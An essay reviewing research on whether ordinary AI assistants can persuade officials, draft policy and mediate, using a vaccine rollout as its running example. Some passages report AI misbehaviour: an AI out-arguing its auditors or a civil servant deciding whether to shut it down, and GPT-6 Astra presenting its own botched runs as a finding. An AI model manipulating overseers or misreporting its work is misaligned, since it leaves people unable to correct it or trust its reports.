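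The participants were very poor at spotting false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether people felt their partner had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. An honest assistant therefore loses little persuasiveness by sticking to the truth, as long as it has enough true things to say, as it would about a cheap vaccine that works. But a ministry would have to check its assistant's claims itself, because it couldn't rely on parents to notice mistakes. Some of the models were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others far less.

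### What is left after ten months?

In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again, and 2,782 people from the attitude experiments rated the same policies, at least five months after the conversation and typically ten. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 pp to 1.9 pp, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 pp to 0.4 pp, which is indistinguishable from zero. The AI's effect was still larger, by 1.5 pp. Participants in the donation experiment got a new £1 after about four and a half months, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it they gave.

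Previous experiments measured the decline at an earlier stage. In Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025), the Cornell professor David Rand said that after a month, about half the effect of a chatbot conversation remained in Britain and a third in the United States.

A simple vote shows what these numbers might mean. Suppose that a referendum on funding the tuberculosis vaccine needs 50% support and starts at 45%. To keep the sum easy, assume that:

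- one point on the agreement scale is worth one percentage point of the vote;
- every voter has exactly one conversation and responds like the participants in the experiments;
- nobody argues the other side, with or without an AI.

If the vote takes place straight after the conversations, canvassers raise support to 51.9%, coached debaters to 54.7% and the AI to 58.9%. Random laypeople fall just short of a majority, at 49.7%. Because canvassers and coached debaters already win, superhuman skill only increases the margin. It would change the result only if support started lower. To win, the AI needs starting support of 36.1%, compared with 40.3% for coached debaters and 43.1% for canvassers.

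If the vote takes place ten months later, the AI's side gets 46.9% and the human side 45.4%, so both lose. Superhuman skill would then decide the result only if support had started between 48.1% and 49.6%. A campaign would gain much more by holding its conversations just before the vote. It might also gain by repeating them, but the follow-up didn't test that.

The first assumption may understate both effects. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to the human groups. If the 55% of voters who didn't already support the policy were all opponents and switched at those rates, the AI would raise support to about 71% and humans would raise it to between 58% and 64%, so the human persuaders would win in this version too. This calculation is too generous, because it ignores supporters who drift away and opponents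 who would have changed their answer anyway.

The second assumption is the least realistic. To gain five points, canvassers would have to talk to 72% of all voters, coached debaters to 52% and the AI to 36%. Real campaigns talk to far fewer. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) cites a campaign in the 2026 US midterm elections in which only 1.7% of the targeted voters replied to its chatbot. At that response rate, the AI would add about 0.24 points to the vote and the coached debaters about 0.16.

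Tadepalli also argues that AI persuasion had no visible effect on the election results, since Republicans did most of the spending on AI-generated adverts but performed worse than the polls had suggested. This is weaker evidence than the reply rate, because an advert isn't a conversation and many other things affect an election.

AI can make up for a low response rate by contacting many more people. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, one political firm sent more than 3 million texts, which led to over 35,000 conversations. At 14 minutes each, those would take one person about 8,000 hours. This is a reason to use AI, but it has little to do with superhuman skill, because an AI only as persuasive as a canvasser would save just as much labour. The savings may also be modest after including the cost of reaching people. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues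 that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods.

### Why do other experiments give different answers?

Until recently, the evidence suggested that AI and humans were about equally persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 comparisons from seven studies with 17,422 participants. The average difference was negligible, at 0.02 standard deviations.

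Hölbling and colleagues' search ended in May 2025, and the newest model it covered was Claude Sonnet 3.7. Five of the 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. In seven, the AI wrote only one message, so it had little chance to use its speed. Older models and shorter formats probably explain much of the difference from the later result, but there were too few studies to show which factor mattered most.

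Changing someone's mind is also different from getting them to act. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports on AI models asking people in the UK to sign real petitions with their own names and email addresses. Across two experiments with 14,779 people, a conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first and 19.7 in the second, compared with a neutral chat. No human persuaders took part, so these figures don't measure how much better an AI is than a person.

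But the petition experiments suggest that an advantage in changing attitudes is a poor guide to changing behaviour. The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that collected the most signatures. Telling the AI to give lots of information worked well on opinions but raised signing the least, by 16.2 percentage points. Helping people plan exactly how they would act raised it by 21.2 points, and a mixture of all the techniques raised it by 23.7 points. Opinions changed mostly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did.

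A vaccination campaign needs both kinds of change. A parent who distrusts the vaccine may need information, while a parent who likes the idea but keeps forgetting to book may need help choosing a day. Many of the US city officials who let a successful letter lapse were like the second parent, and 37 facts about the letter would probably not have helped them. However, the Save the Children experiment shows that the AI's advantage can extend to action. In that experiment, the AI was told to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves, an approach that had worked well at prompting action in the petition experiments.

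The smallest effect comes from a field experiment that hid the chatbot's purpose. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

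Eight weeks of hidden persuasion shifted views by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 pp on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 pp. The same study therefore produced both a typical laboratory result and a tiny field result. The difference is most likely due to exposure, because a chatbot that waits for the subject to arise may get very few chances to argue. As the researchers point out, a chatbot can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation, so experiments that put people in one probably overstate the danger to democracies. They probably also overstate what a health ministry could achieve with parents who are busy with other things.

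Persuasion also weakens when the persuader is honest about its purpose. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 UK adults chat with the same persuasive bot under different labels. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points among people who saw no label and by 13.1 among those prominently told they were talking to an AI. The notice probably made no difference because nearly everyone had already realized this. When the researchers also revealed that the bot was trying to persuade people, and showed its instructions, support rose by only 6.3 points.

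If disclosure also halved the 13.9 pp effect, an AI persuader that disclosed its instructions would achieve about 7 pp, roughly what the canvassers achieved. That comparison isn't quite fair, because the canvassers didn't disclose theirs. The bot's instructions also told it to conceal its goal, and learning this may have annoyed people more than the goal itself did. A vaccine assistant that wasn't concealing anything might lose less of its effect. But Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also found that people who knew the bot's purpose thought worse of the campaign behind it and wanted stronger penalties for it, which should worry a ministry.

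### Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that people in some fields already perform close to the best possible level, because the remaining errors are due to chance. Their examples included forecasting and persuasion.

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". This is narrower than the claim people often remember, that AI won't be better than humans at persuasion. They stressed the self-interest condition and complained that earlier tests had asked people to give up very little. They discounted one test that asked people to give a £20 bonus to charity, partly because people often donate voluntarily.

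By that standard, none of the results so far settles the question. Changing a survey answer requires no sacrifice, and giving away a £1 bonus is an even smaller sacrifice than the one they had already set aside. A Google DeepMind study comes somewhat closer. According to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Finds Gemini Can Shift People's Beliefs and Spending*, it involved 10,101 people and used real money, including investments in a fictional fund. But it compared the AI with written information cards, so it can't show whether a trained human would have done as well.

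*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical response to the essay, lists the essay's prediction about persuasion among those that events have falsified or soon will. "Falsified" is too strong for the prediction as written, but the evidence against the reasoning behind it is stronger. If human persuaders were already near the limit, the AI shouldn't have beaten world champions by several points on every kind of issue. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that computers are faster than people but thought this was irrelevant to most tasks, and speed turned out to matter a lot in written argument.

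They could reasonably reply that their prediction about forecasting allowed for teams of people with simple automated tools, and that they made the same prediction about persuasion. In the experiments, each debater worked alone. The researchers also disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-written text, so debaters had to type every argument during the chat. A team with prepared paragraphs could send far more claims per minute and might close much of the gap.

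The condition about self-interest also limits how much the prediction matters here. Parents who accept a safe vaccine are usually acting in their child's interest, so an AI could be far better than humans at persuading them without contradicting Narayanan and Kapoor. The prediction matters more for safety because, if it holds, an assistant that is very good at explaining vaccines would be no better than a human con artist at talking an official into something harmful.

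### Can a persuader this good be weak?

The assistants in the original proposal were supposed to be weak and well understood. The AI persuaders in these experiments were general-purpose models, ranging from OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o, released in 2024, to models from 2026. They learned from vast amounts of human writing and can do many things besides argue. Whatever the source of their persuasive advantage, they contain extensive models of humans, which nobody can explain in detail. They aren't weak in the sense Kumar and Garrabrant's argument requires.

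Persuasive skill could also undermine supervision. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that an AI with bad objectives could use it to influence its auditors. An AI that can out-argue a champion debater can presumably also out-argue a civil servant deciding whether to shut it down.

Limiting the length and speed of the AI's messages is a partial solution, since this was enough to bring its persuasiveness down to the level of the best humans. Such a limit is easy to impose, and an outsider can check it by looking at the messages. But it restricts only the model's output, not its knowledge, and wouldn't stop it from finding a security flaw or carefully choosing one misleading sentence.

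Using a smaller model would be a more thorough solution, and persuasiveness doesn't seem to depend on size alone. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared seven leading models and found that Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. In the earlier experiment that Simon describes, larger models were more persuasive, but extra training in persuasion made more difference than size. A ministry might therefore get a good persuader by giving a fairly small model this training, but doing so would bring back the incentive to manipulate seen in the 2024 feedback experiment.

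A safer approach may be to give a modest model plenty of checked facts and not reward it for agreement. Some campaign software already does part of this. The founder of Convos.ai, which provides chatbots to US campaigns, told CBS News that its agents discuss only the material a campaign has loaded. If the number of facts is what persuades people, an assistant like this could do well with little information about the person it is talking to. It would still need enough general ability to follow a conversation, and Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test how small a model can be and still match a canvasser.

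### Officials, old friends and larger sacrifices

All of this evidence comes from members of the public, most of them paid participants. The experiments didn't test ministers deciding how to spend a budget or regulators who would have to defend an approval in court. Officials usually know their subject, and the AI's advantage was somewhat smaller among better-informed participants: 5.4 pp for people fairly high on the researchers' measure of knowledge, compared with 7.0 pp for people fairly low on it. Officials also have colleagues to consult, weeks to think, and instructions from superiors. Persuasion also leaves financial incentives unchanged. Hearing more good arguments for the new die wouldn't have raised the pay of a cutter in Sialkot who stood to lose wages.

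The persuaders were also strangers to the people they talked to. Hackenburg and colleagues note that their result may not extend to persuaders the audience already knows and trusts, such as a doctor writing to a patient. They didn't test experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians, or any voice or in-person conversations. Some of the hardest work in getting a vaccine adopted happens in relationships that last for years, where someone who exaggerates to win an argument will have to deal with the same person again.

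Participants could also change their answer, or give away a pound, without risking anything they cared about. Results from real elections suggest that firmer opinions are harder to move. In the experiments that Rand described to AFP, chatbots shifted Donald Trump's supporters towards Kamala Harris by almost four points out of 100 before the 2024 US election, while opposition supporters in Canada and Poland moved by up to ten.

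Health may be a difficult subject too. In Google DeepMind's study, the AI had its weakest effects there and its strongest in finance. The researchers suggested that safety rules may have made the model more cautious and repetitive about health. A developer could relax those rules for a vaccine assistant, but would then have to keep it from giving dangerous medical advice.

The experiment with Brazilian mayors comes closer to persuading a minister, but the presenter was a person, so it can't show whether an AI would have done better.

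## Can assistants of ordinary ability draft the policies and applications?

Even with a health minister's backing, the tuberculosis vaccine can't be used until somebody drafts the paperwork, including the application to the medicines regulator and a rule on compensation for injuries. Each document has to fit existing law. Governments have started giving AI systems parts of this work. People read such documents before they take effect, so a drafter's mistakes are tolerable if somebody catches them in time. The chance of catching them varies from step to step.

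| Step | What good work looks like | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the governing law | Every relevant statute and ruling, none of them invented or out of date | A lawyer, who can look up each citation quickly but has to repeat the search to find what's missing |
| Choosing the instrument (a statute, a licence, guidance, a subsidy) | Something the government has the power to use and that suits the problem | Lawyers can check the power, but the choice is political |
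| Writing the text | One clear answer in every case that comes up | Lawyers, the people the rule affects and, eventually, a court |
| Estimating effects | A figure that others can reproduce, with honest error margins | Analysts with the same data and, years later, anyone who looks at the results |
| Answering objections | A reply to every serious point | The objectors |
| Revising | A fix that doesn't break another clause | Anyone willing to read the whole text again |

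### A draft rule in 20 minutes

The news organisation ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation plans to write regulations with its own version of Google's Gemini. Writing a complex federal rule can take months or years. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told colleagues that Gemini should produce a draft in 20 minutes at most, and that a rule should go from idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days. He said "We want good enough," and wasn't asking for a perfect rule or even a very good one.

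At a demonstration in December 2025, a presenter typed in keywords for a topic the audience had suggested, and Gemini produced something resembling a notice of proposed rulemaking, the public filing in which a US agency sets out a rule it wants to make. But one employee recalled that the document seemed to lack the actual text that would go into the Code of Federal Regulations. The presenter estimated that Gemini could do 80–90% of the work, and one employee came away thinking that the staff's job would be to proofread the result. The department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule, which it had not yet published.

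These are mostly anonymous recollections of a sales pitch, so they're poor evidence of what a careful lawyer could get out of Gemini. Tests of similar work are better evidence. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* describes GDPval, a 2025 OpenAI benchmark in which experts compared work by AI models and by professionals without knowing which was which. Claude Opus 4.1, now an old model, came close to matching the professionals and did particularly well on government tasks. But each task came with all the necessary context. Models did worse in jobs that involve working out what a client really wants.

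The Harvey LAB-AA benchmark tests legal drafting by giving a model a detailed brief and a set of documents. A submission with an invented citation scores zero on the main measure, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra passed more than twice as often as Claude Fable 5.2. This comparison doesn't show how often a lawyer could use the model's work without changes.

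The vaccine application suits AI better than the compensation rule does. The regulator sets out what an application must contain, and the facts are in the manufacturer's files. The regulator's staff will also check it for gaps and ask questions before anyone gets a dose. For the compensation rule, someone first has to decide what it should achieve, and they can't get that from a template.

### Sorting the public's objections

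The UK government has measured its use of AI more carefully. It runs about 600 public consultations a year, some of which draw more than 100,000 responses, and analysing them takes civil servants hundreds of thousands of hours. Its Incubator for AI built a tool called Consult, which proposes a list of themes for each question and then labels every response with themes from that list.

Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025), in *Consult Evaluation*, tested the tool on a live Scottish consultation about regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures. They work for the Incubator, so they were evaluating their own product. Scottish Government policy staff first reviewed the list of themes. Six expert reviewers then divided up the responses and checked and corrected the labels Consult had given each one. They left the labels unchanged in 60% of cases and took a median of 23 seconds per response.

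The evaluation measured agreement with F1, which is twice the number of labels the tool and the reviewer share, divided by the number of labels the tool used plus the number the reviewer used. If Consult finds themes A and B and the reviewer finds A, B and C, the score is 2 × 2 / (2 + 3) = 0.8. Consult averaged 0.76. Two human reviewers scored 0.81 against each other in an earlier evaluation, so the tool agreed with people nearly as much as people agree with one another. Consult's score may slightly overstate its agreement with people, because the Scottish reviewers started from its answers and tired reviewers tend to leave answers unchanged.

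Makinson and colleagues argue that policy depends more on the ranking of themes than on exact counts, and the ranking changed little. The average theme moved about one place or less on every question, but on four of the six questions one theme moved four or five places.

Consult was much worse at identifying objections that weren't on its list. It used the label "Other", meant for responses that raised something new, 47 times, while the reviewers used it 793 times. In about a third of the cases where the reviewers added "Other", they also removed "No Reason Given", so Consult had treated a reason that wasn't on its list as no reason. Some of the reviewers' uses of "Other" were mistakes or a way of marking a response as negative. The reviewers later said that most of the missing themes had been on a longer list that Consult generated and then condensed, which suggests a fairly easy fix.

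Even so, this weakness matters in a drafter. The ministry probably already knew about a familiar complaint that 300 people make. One pharmacist's comment that the rule doesn't account for vaccines stored in village shops could be the most useful response, but a ranking by frequency would put it last.

Consult's next big test was the Independent Water Commission's 2025 call for evidence on water regulation in England and Wales, which drew over 50,000 responses. Consult sorted them in about two hours for £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking the results, according to National Technology News' *Government reveals AI sped up decision to axe Ofwat*. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports F1 scores of 0.79 and 0.82, compared with 0.74 between human reviewers.

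At the Scottish pace of 23 seconds per response, people could check about 3,400 responses in 22 hours, or 7% of the total. Reading every one would have taken around 320 hours. So the time saved comes largely from people not reading most of the responses. That's reasonable if the aim is to count common views, but they probably wouldn't read the pharmacist's comment.

### Estimating what a policy will do

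Ministers also want to know what a rule will cost and whom it will help. *AI is swallowing maths. Is economics next?*, an Economist article in the Hindustan Times, describes a University of Zurich project in which AI agents write whole studies of government policies using public data. Two of the researchers there had an AI verifier check 1,000 of these studies. It found errors in all of them and severe errors in 842, including some that invalidated a study's main result. The project carries a warning not to use its papers for policymaking.

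For a rough human comparison, The Economist and a research-checking firm examined 100 papers that leading economics journals had accepted in 2026, and found a grave error in one in ten. The comparison favors the human papers, because referees had already weeded out weak ones and the two exercises used different checks. But these differences would need to have a large effect to explain the gap between 84% and 10%.

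Checking such studies is harder than checking a citation. An agent can, with little effort, analyse the same data in hundreds of ways until a result looks significant. Nic Fishman and Gabriel Sekeres calculated that a reader would need about 7,000 robustness checks on an agent's paper, compared with 50 on a person's. AI does much better when someone else has chosen the method. In another study, agents tried to reproduce 48 social-science papers from the raw data and a description of the methods. Where the results differed, the fault was in the human work about as often as in the AI's. A ministry might therefore get more from an assistant that checks its economists' estimates than from one that makes its own.

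The research group Epoch AI found a similar pattern when it tested six models on its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported in November that none of them met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities. On research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas, stick with their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a good reason not to let a model be the only reviewer of its own draft.

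An October round with slightly older models shows what the tasks were like. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning research. Each model got roughly the context a new employee would get and had one attempt, with no human help. In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other models. Astra allowed those models too little text, so 22% of the runs returned no answer, and then presented the failures as a key finding about the models. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives this as an example of how models struggle with open-ended work. The leaders in the October round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the grading criteria on average.

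An assistant could make the same mistake in a policy analysis. If half the clinics in a province failed to send in their figures, it might report that vaccination had collapsed there. An official who knows the province would catch this at once, but one who sees only the finished chart might not.

AI drafts may still be useful to a ministry despite Epoch's result. A score of 100% means that the work needs no human correction, and few first drafts by people would pass that test either. Epoch also dropped a chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, so the failures on every task are partly due to which tasks were kept. The tasks were research and design for one organisation with exacting tastes, and didn't include writing law. But the test does undermine the idea that a ministry could take the person out of the process.

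It also makes it harder to keep the assistant weak, which the original proposal requires. In the October round, open-weight models, which trail the leading closed models, struggled even with well-defined tasks. A limited system might do well at a narrow job like labelling consultation responses, but analysing a policy seems to need more general ability than any available model has.

### What expert review misses

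The main argument that drafting needs only near-human skill is that a draft has no effect until someone adopts it, so people can correct it first. A parent talking to a persuasive chatbot has to respond on the spot, but a ministry's lawyers can spend a month checking every reference in a draft and consulting colleagues. The draft only has to be good enough for them to bring it up to standard.

This works well for errors visible on the page, such as an invented ruling or a wrong date. But as models improve, more of their errors are omissions. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports on a June 2026 test built from thousands of emails, transcripts and data files. Weaker models missed relevant files or produced unusable work. Stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that a reader could find only by combining several sources.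 The best model met every criterion on 3% of tasks. To catch such an omission, a reviewer has to redo much of the research.

Reviewing a draft can also take more time than the draft saves. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* describes an early 2026 test in which Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article that looked fine on the surface but had so many problems that the researcher would rather have rewritten it from scratch. Models have improved since then, but a ministry should still time its reviewers before assuming that a 20-minute draft saves work.

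Other errors appear only when somebody uses the rule. Suppose the compensation rule says that the manufacturer must pay anyone injured by "a defective batch". The vaccine keeps for a month without a fridge, but a clinic stores it that way for five weeks, and a child falls ill. The manufacturer refuses to pay because the batch was fine when it left the factory. The clinic says nobody told it about the limit, and a court has to decide what "defective" means. Six good lawyers could have read the rule and approved it, because nothing in it looks wrong.

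A superhuman drafter might have foreseen the dispute, but so might a clinic manager if someone had asked. An assistant of ordinary ability could also write out 200 situations, from a flooded warehouse to a mislabelled box, and ask the lawyers who would pay in each. This would catch many gaps with little effort, though not those in situations nobody thought to list. To deal with those, it helps to use an instrument that the government can change quickly. Officials can correct a storage limit within weeks if it is in guidance, but correcting a statute may have to wait for parliament.

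Human drafters make such mistakes too, so an AI draft needn't be flawless to be worth using. The acceptable error rate depends on the subject. "Good enough" may be fine for a rule about the format of a form, but the Department of Transportation also writes safety rules for aircraft and gas pipelines, where the first sign of a gap could be an accident.

Sometimes the wording of a policy is clear and the dispute is about who loses. According to the Scottish Government's *Regulation and licensing of non-surgical cosmetic procedures*, ministers moved from a proposal to license all procedures to one that would restrict some of them to certain settings, and in some cases to healthcare professionals. If the definition of a restricted procedure covers a beautician's main treatment, the beautician could lose their business and a nearby clinic could gain the customers.

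An expert reviewer can confirm that such a definition is lawful and clear, but expertise doesn't settle what it should cover. The reviewer may not notice that there was a choice to make, especially if an assistant has picked a familiar definition from another country's law. The best check is to show the draft to the people it could hurt, since they have good reason to read it closely. This takes no special insight into people, but the readers must include beauticians as well as doctors.

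### More drafters, same number of deciders

AI relieves the shortage of people to write and sort documents. The UK government says that the AI tool Consult sped up the decision to abolish Ofwat, the water regulator, by freeing experts to work on recommendations. In that case, analysis was part of what delayed the decision.

The delay often comes after drafting. Suppose a ministry takes six months to draft a rule and then waits a year for approval. An assistant that cuts drafting to a day reduces the total from 18 months to about 12, and a superhuman drafter could save at most one more day. If the ministry then sends out five times as many drafts, approval could take longer. Zerzan told his colleagues that the department was "flooding the zone", but that doesn't give the White House office that reviews its rules any more reviewers.

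An assistant also can't supply the authority to decide. A minister has to answer to parliament for the compensation rule, and a US agency has to show a court that it reached its rule through reasoned decision-making. Better drafts wouldn't have given a decision-maker's backing to the US city officials who wanted that more than technical help.

Reviewers are also scarce, and a government can easily mistake them for drafters it no longer needs. The Department of Transportation had a net loss of nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees in the year before its plan became public, including more than 100 attorneys. Gemini can do some of the writing those attorneys did. But the plan also relies on experienced staff to notice when the rule is missing from a draft, and the department now has fewer of them.

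## Can assistants of ordinary ability bring stakeholders to agreement?

Even with good paperwork, the tuberculosis vaccine won't progress if the manufacturer, the fund and the regulator are all waiting for each other. People call this a coordination problem, but they also use the term for situations that need different remedies.

The vaccine's three parties have an assurance problem. They would all gain from going ahead together, but none wants to go first without knowing the others will follow. A conditional contract can assure them of this. The fund signs an order that becomes binding if the regulator approves the vaccine, the manufacturer uses the order to borrow money for the plant, and the plant produces the data the regulator wants. The manufacturer would own a useless plant if the regulator refused, so the fund might also have to promise to cover part of the loss. Somebody has to ask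 each party what it is waiting for and write conditions that fit together, which a competent lawyer can do.

In a bargaining problem, the parties want different things, but at least one deal would leave them all better off than no deal. Suppose the fund offers 50 cents a dose for one year and the manufacturer asks for 60. If the manufacturer would take 50 cents in return for a five-year order, and the fund expects to need the vaccine for five years anyway, a five-year contract at 50 cents suits both. They may never discover this, because each has a reason to hide what terms it would accept. Skill matters more here, since a good mediator can find such a deal.

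Sometimes one party loses under every deal on offer. A company that rents refrigerated lorries to clinics will lose business to a vaccine that can travel without a fridge. If the ministry depends on that company for its deliveries, the company can hold up the programme, and better wording won't change its interests. Somebody has to compensate it, as the researchers did with the cutters in Sialkot, or an authority has to go ahead without its consent. Zeckhauser (1981), in *Preferred Policies When There is a Concern for Probability of Adoption*, treated a policy's chance of adoption as depending on who gains, who loses and by how much. He looked at ten pieces of environmental legislation and described ways to spread the costs, such as phasing a policy in or coupling it with another bill. Skill helps to identify the losers and find a cheap way to compensate them, but overcoming their opposition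 mostly takes money or power.

An authority can also push parties towards their own deal. *Diversity Without Fidelity* (2026) bases its simulated negotiations on negotiated rulemaking, a US practice in which an agency lets the affected parties negotiate a rule before adopting it. The parties know that the agency will decide whatever they leave unresolved.

Real cases can mix these problems. In *Day After an AIDS Vaccine is Discovered*, Levin predicted long conflicts after such a discovery. Drug and insurance companies would fear criticism for delaying the vaccine and for any later side effects. They might defend themselves by publicly stressing its risks, which would damage confidence in it before it reached the market. If that is right, a rule on who pays for side effects might help more than a gifted mediator, because it would give the companies less reason to stress the risks.

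### The arithmetic of ten approvals

Suppose the vaccine needs approval from ten veto players, who decide independently and each have a 90% chance of saying yes. The chance that all ten agree is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. A better negotiator who raises each player's chance to 95% raises the chance that all ten agree to about 60%. A small advantage in each decision becomes a large one for the whole project, which seems a good argument for superhuman skill.

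But if the ordinary negotiator can try three times at each approval, the chance of three refusals in a row is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. Each approval then has a 99.9% chance and the whole project has a 99% chance, which is a far larger improvement than the extra skill gave.

This works only if refusals depend partly on luck. An official who was too busy to read the proposal might agree next month, but a company that refuses because it would lose money will refuse again. In the table, a "fixed" refusal is one that repeating the same offer cannot change.

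| Case | Chance at each approval | Chance of getting all ten |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, ordinary skill | 90% | 35% |
| One attempt, higher skill | 95% | 60% |
| Three attempts, no refusals fixed | 99.9% | 99% |
| Three attempts, half the refusals fixed | About 95% | 60% |
| Three attempts, all refusals fixed | 90% | 35% |
| One attempt, only five approvals needed | 90% | 59% |

If half the refusals are fixed, persistence helps about as much as the better negotiator does. Greater skill may not change fixed refusals either, unless it produces a better offer. Cutting the number of approvals from ten to five also helps about as much, and a government can sometimes do that by putting several decisions before one committee.

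The political scientists Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky made this kind of calculation famous, and it makes the success of any government programme look surprising. Alexander (1989) replied in *Improbable Implementation* that the result depends on the model's assumptions and that the probabilities have no empirical basis. Independence is an especially doubtful assumption. Once a respected regulator has approved the vaccine, other bodies may find it easier to agree, and if the first approval guaranteed the other nine, the project would have a 90% chance of success. Repeated attempts may not be independent either, because an official may be less patient the third time. A second application can also take a year.

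### The Habermas Machine

In the best-known test of an AI mediator, Google DeepMind researchers built a system called the Habermas Machine and tried it in experiments with 5,734 people in the UK (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024, *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*). They named it after Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would agree if they could deliberate under ideal conditions.

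Small groups, usually of five, considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person privately wrote a short opinion. One language model then drafted many possible group statements, while a second predicted how each member would rank them. The system used these predicted rankings in a simulated election to pick the statements to show the group. Members ranked those statements, wrote criticisms of the winner, and ranked revised versions. The process took about 15 minutes per question.

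To compare the machine with people, the researchers formed 75 groups and randomly chose one member of each to be the mediator. These mediators were amateurs, but they got some training and a bonus for each statement the group preferred. Group members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. The comparison covered only first drafts, because the human mediators had no chance to revise their statements after criticism.

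The discussions also changed opinions. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the shares of a group on each side, so a group split four to one scores 60 percentage points. Agreement rose by about 8 points on average. In one set of groups, the share that was unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. No such change occurred when people only read and rated each other's opinions.

Opinions converged in a similar way in the rounds where a human mediator's statement beat the machine's. This exploratory analysis bears on whether ordinary skill is enough, because it suggests that consulting everyone privately and offering a joint statement may matter more than who writes the statement. Tessler and colleagues thought the main opportunity was a fair process that could run quickly and at large scale, rather than "superhuman" mediation. The machine wrote a statement in seconds, while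 people needed several minutes.

They also held a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. After discussion using the machine, support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%. Views on Brexit, which many people had probably settled on years before, didn't change.

The participants had nothing to lose by endorsing a statement, unlike a manufacturer that signs a contract and has to keep it. A follow-up, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), describes common ground as propositions that people accept for the sake of a conversation without necessarily believing them deeply. Finding common ground before a vote or a structured negotiation can show where people really disagree. Some critics object even to this aim. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that optimising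 for consensus may conflict with deliberation, because Habermas didn't think that people should direct their discussions towards it.

The Habermas Machine is encouraging for the use of weak assistants. It ran on fine-tuned versions of Chinchilla, a language model that was already old by 2024, and the researchers found some evidence that it did better than a prompted Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and newer model. But the part that predicts each person's rankings is a human model in Kumar and Garrabrant's sense, and the system was trained to win people's endorsement. The researchers checked whether slanted statements explained the changes in opinion and found no evidence that they did, but a government that retrained the system for contract talks would have to repeat that check.

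### Mediating a quarrel

Disputes are harder than policy discussions, because the parties may be angry and can walk away. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) had 164 people play an online seller in a dispute about a basketball jersey. GPT-4o played the buyer, who believed the seller had sent the wrong jersey. The two sides argued about a refund, an apology and the bad reviews they had posted about each other. Some disputes had an AI mediator that used GPT-5, some had a human mediator from an online survey site, and some had no mediator.

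The AI proposed a trade at 38% of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7% for the human mediators. It would offer a specific exchange, such as a refund for a returned jersey with both reviews updated, where a human might say that both sides had to compromise. The sellers' messages also became less negative after the AI stepped in, though another language model scored them and agreed only moderately with human raters.

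Yet the AI mediator did not clearly increase agreements. Disputes ended without a deal 47% of the time with the AI, 54% with no mediator and 58% with a human mediator. With 50 to 59 disputes in each group, those differences could easily be due to chance. The AI may have helped people find more valuable deals when their priorities differed, but the evidence was borderline.

The human mediators were novices, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the AI reached a professional standard. Professional mediators also fail often, and their results vary. In the mediation programme of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 68% of cases settled in 2024 and 52% in 2025. Those cases were real lawsuits, so their settlement rates aren't comparable with results from the experiment's disputes over a jersey.

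The AI's style may also put some people off. *From Moderation to Mediation* (2025) compared mediation messages for online arguments and found that AI messages were much longer and harder to read, while human mediators asked more questions and addressed people more directly.

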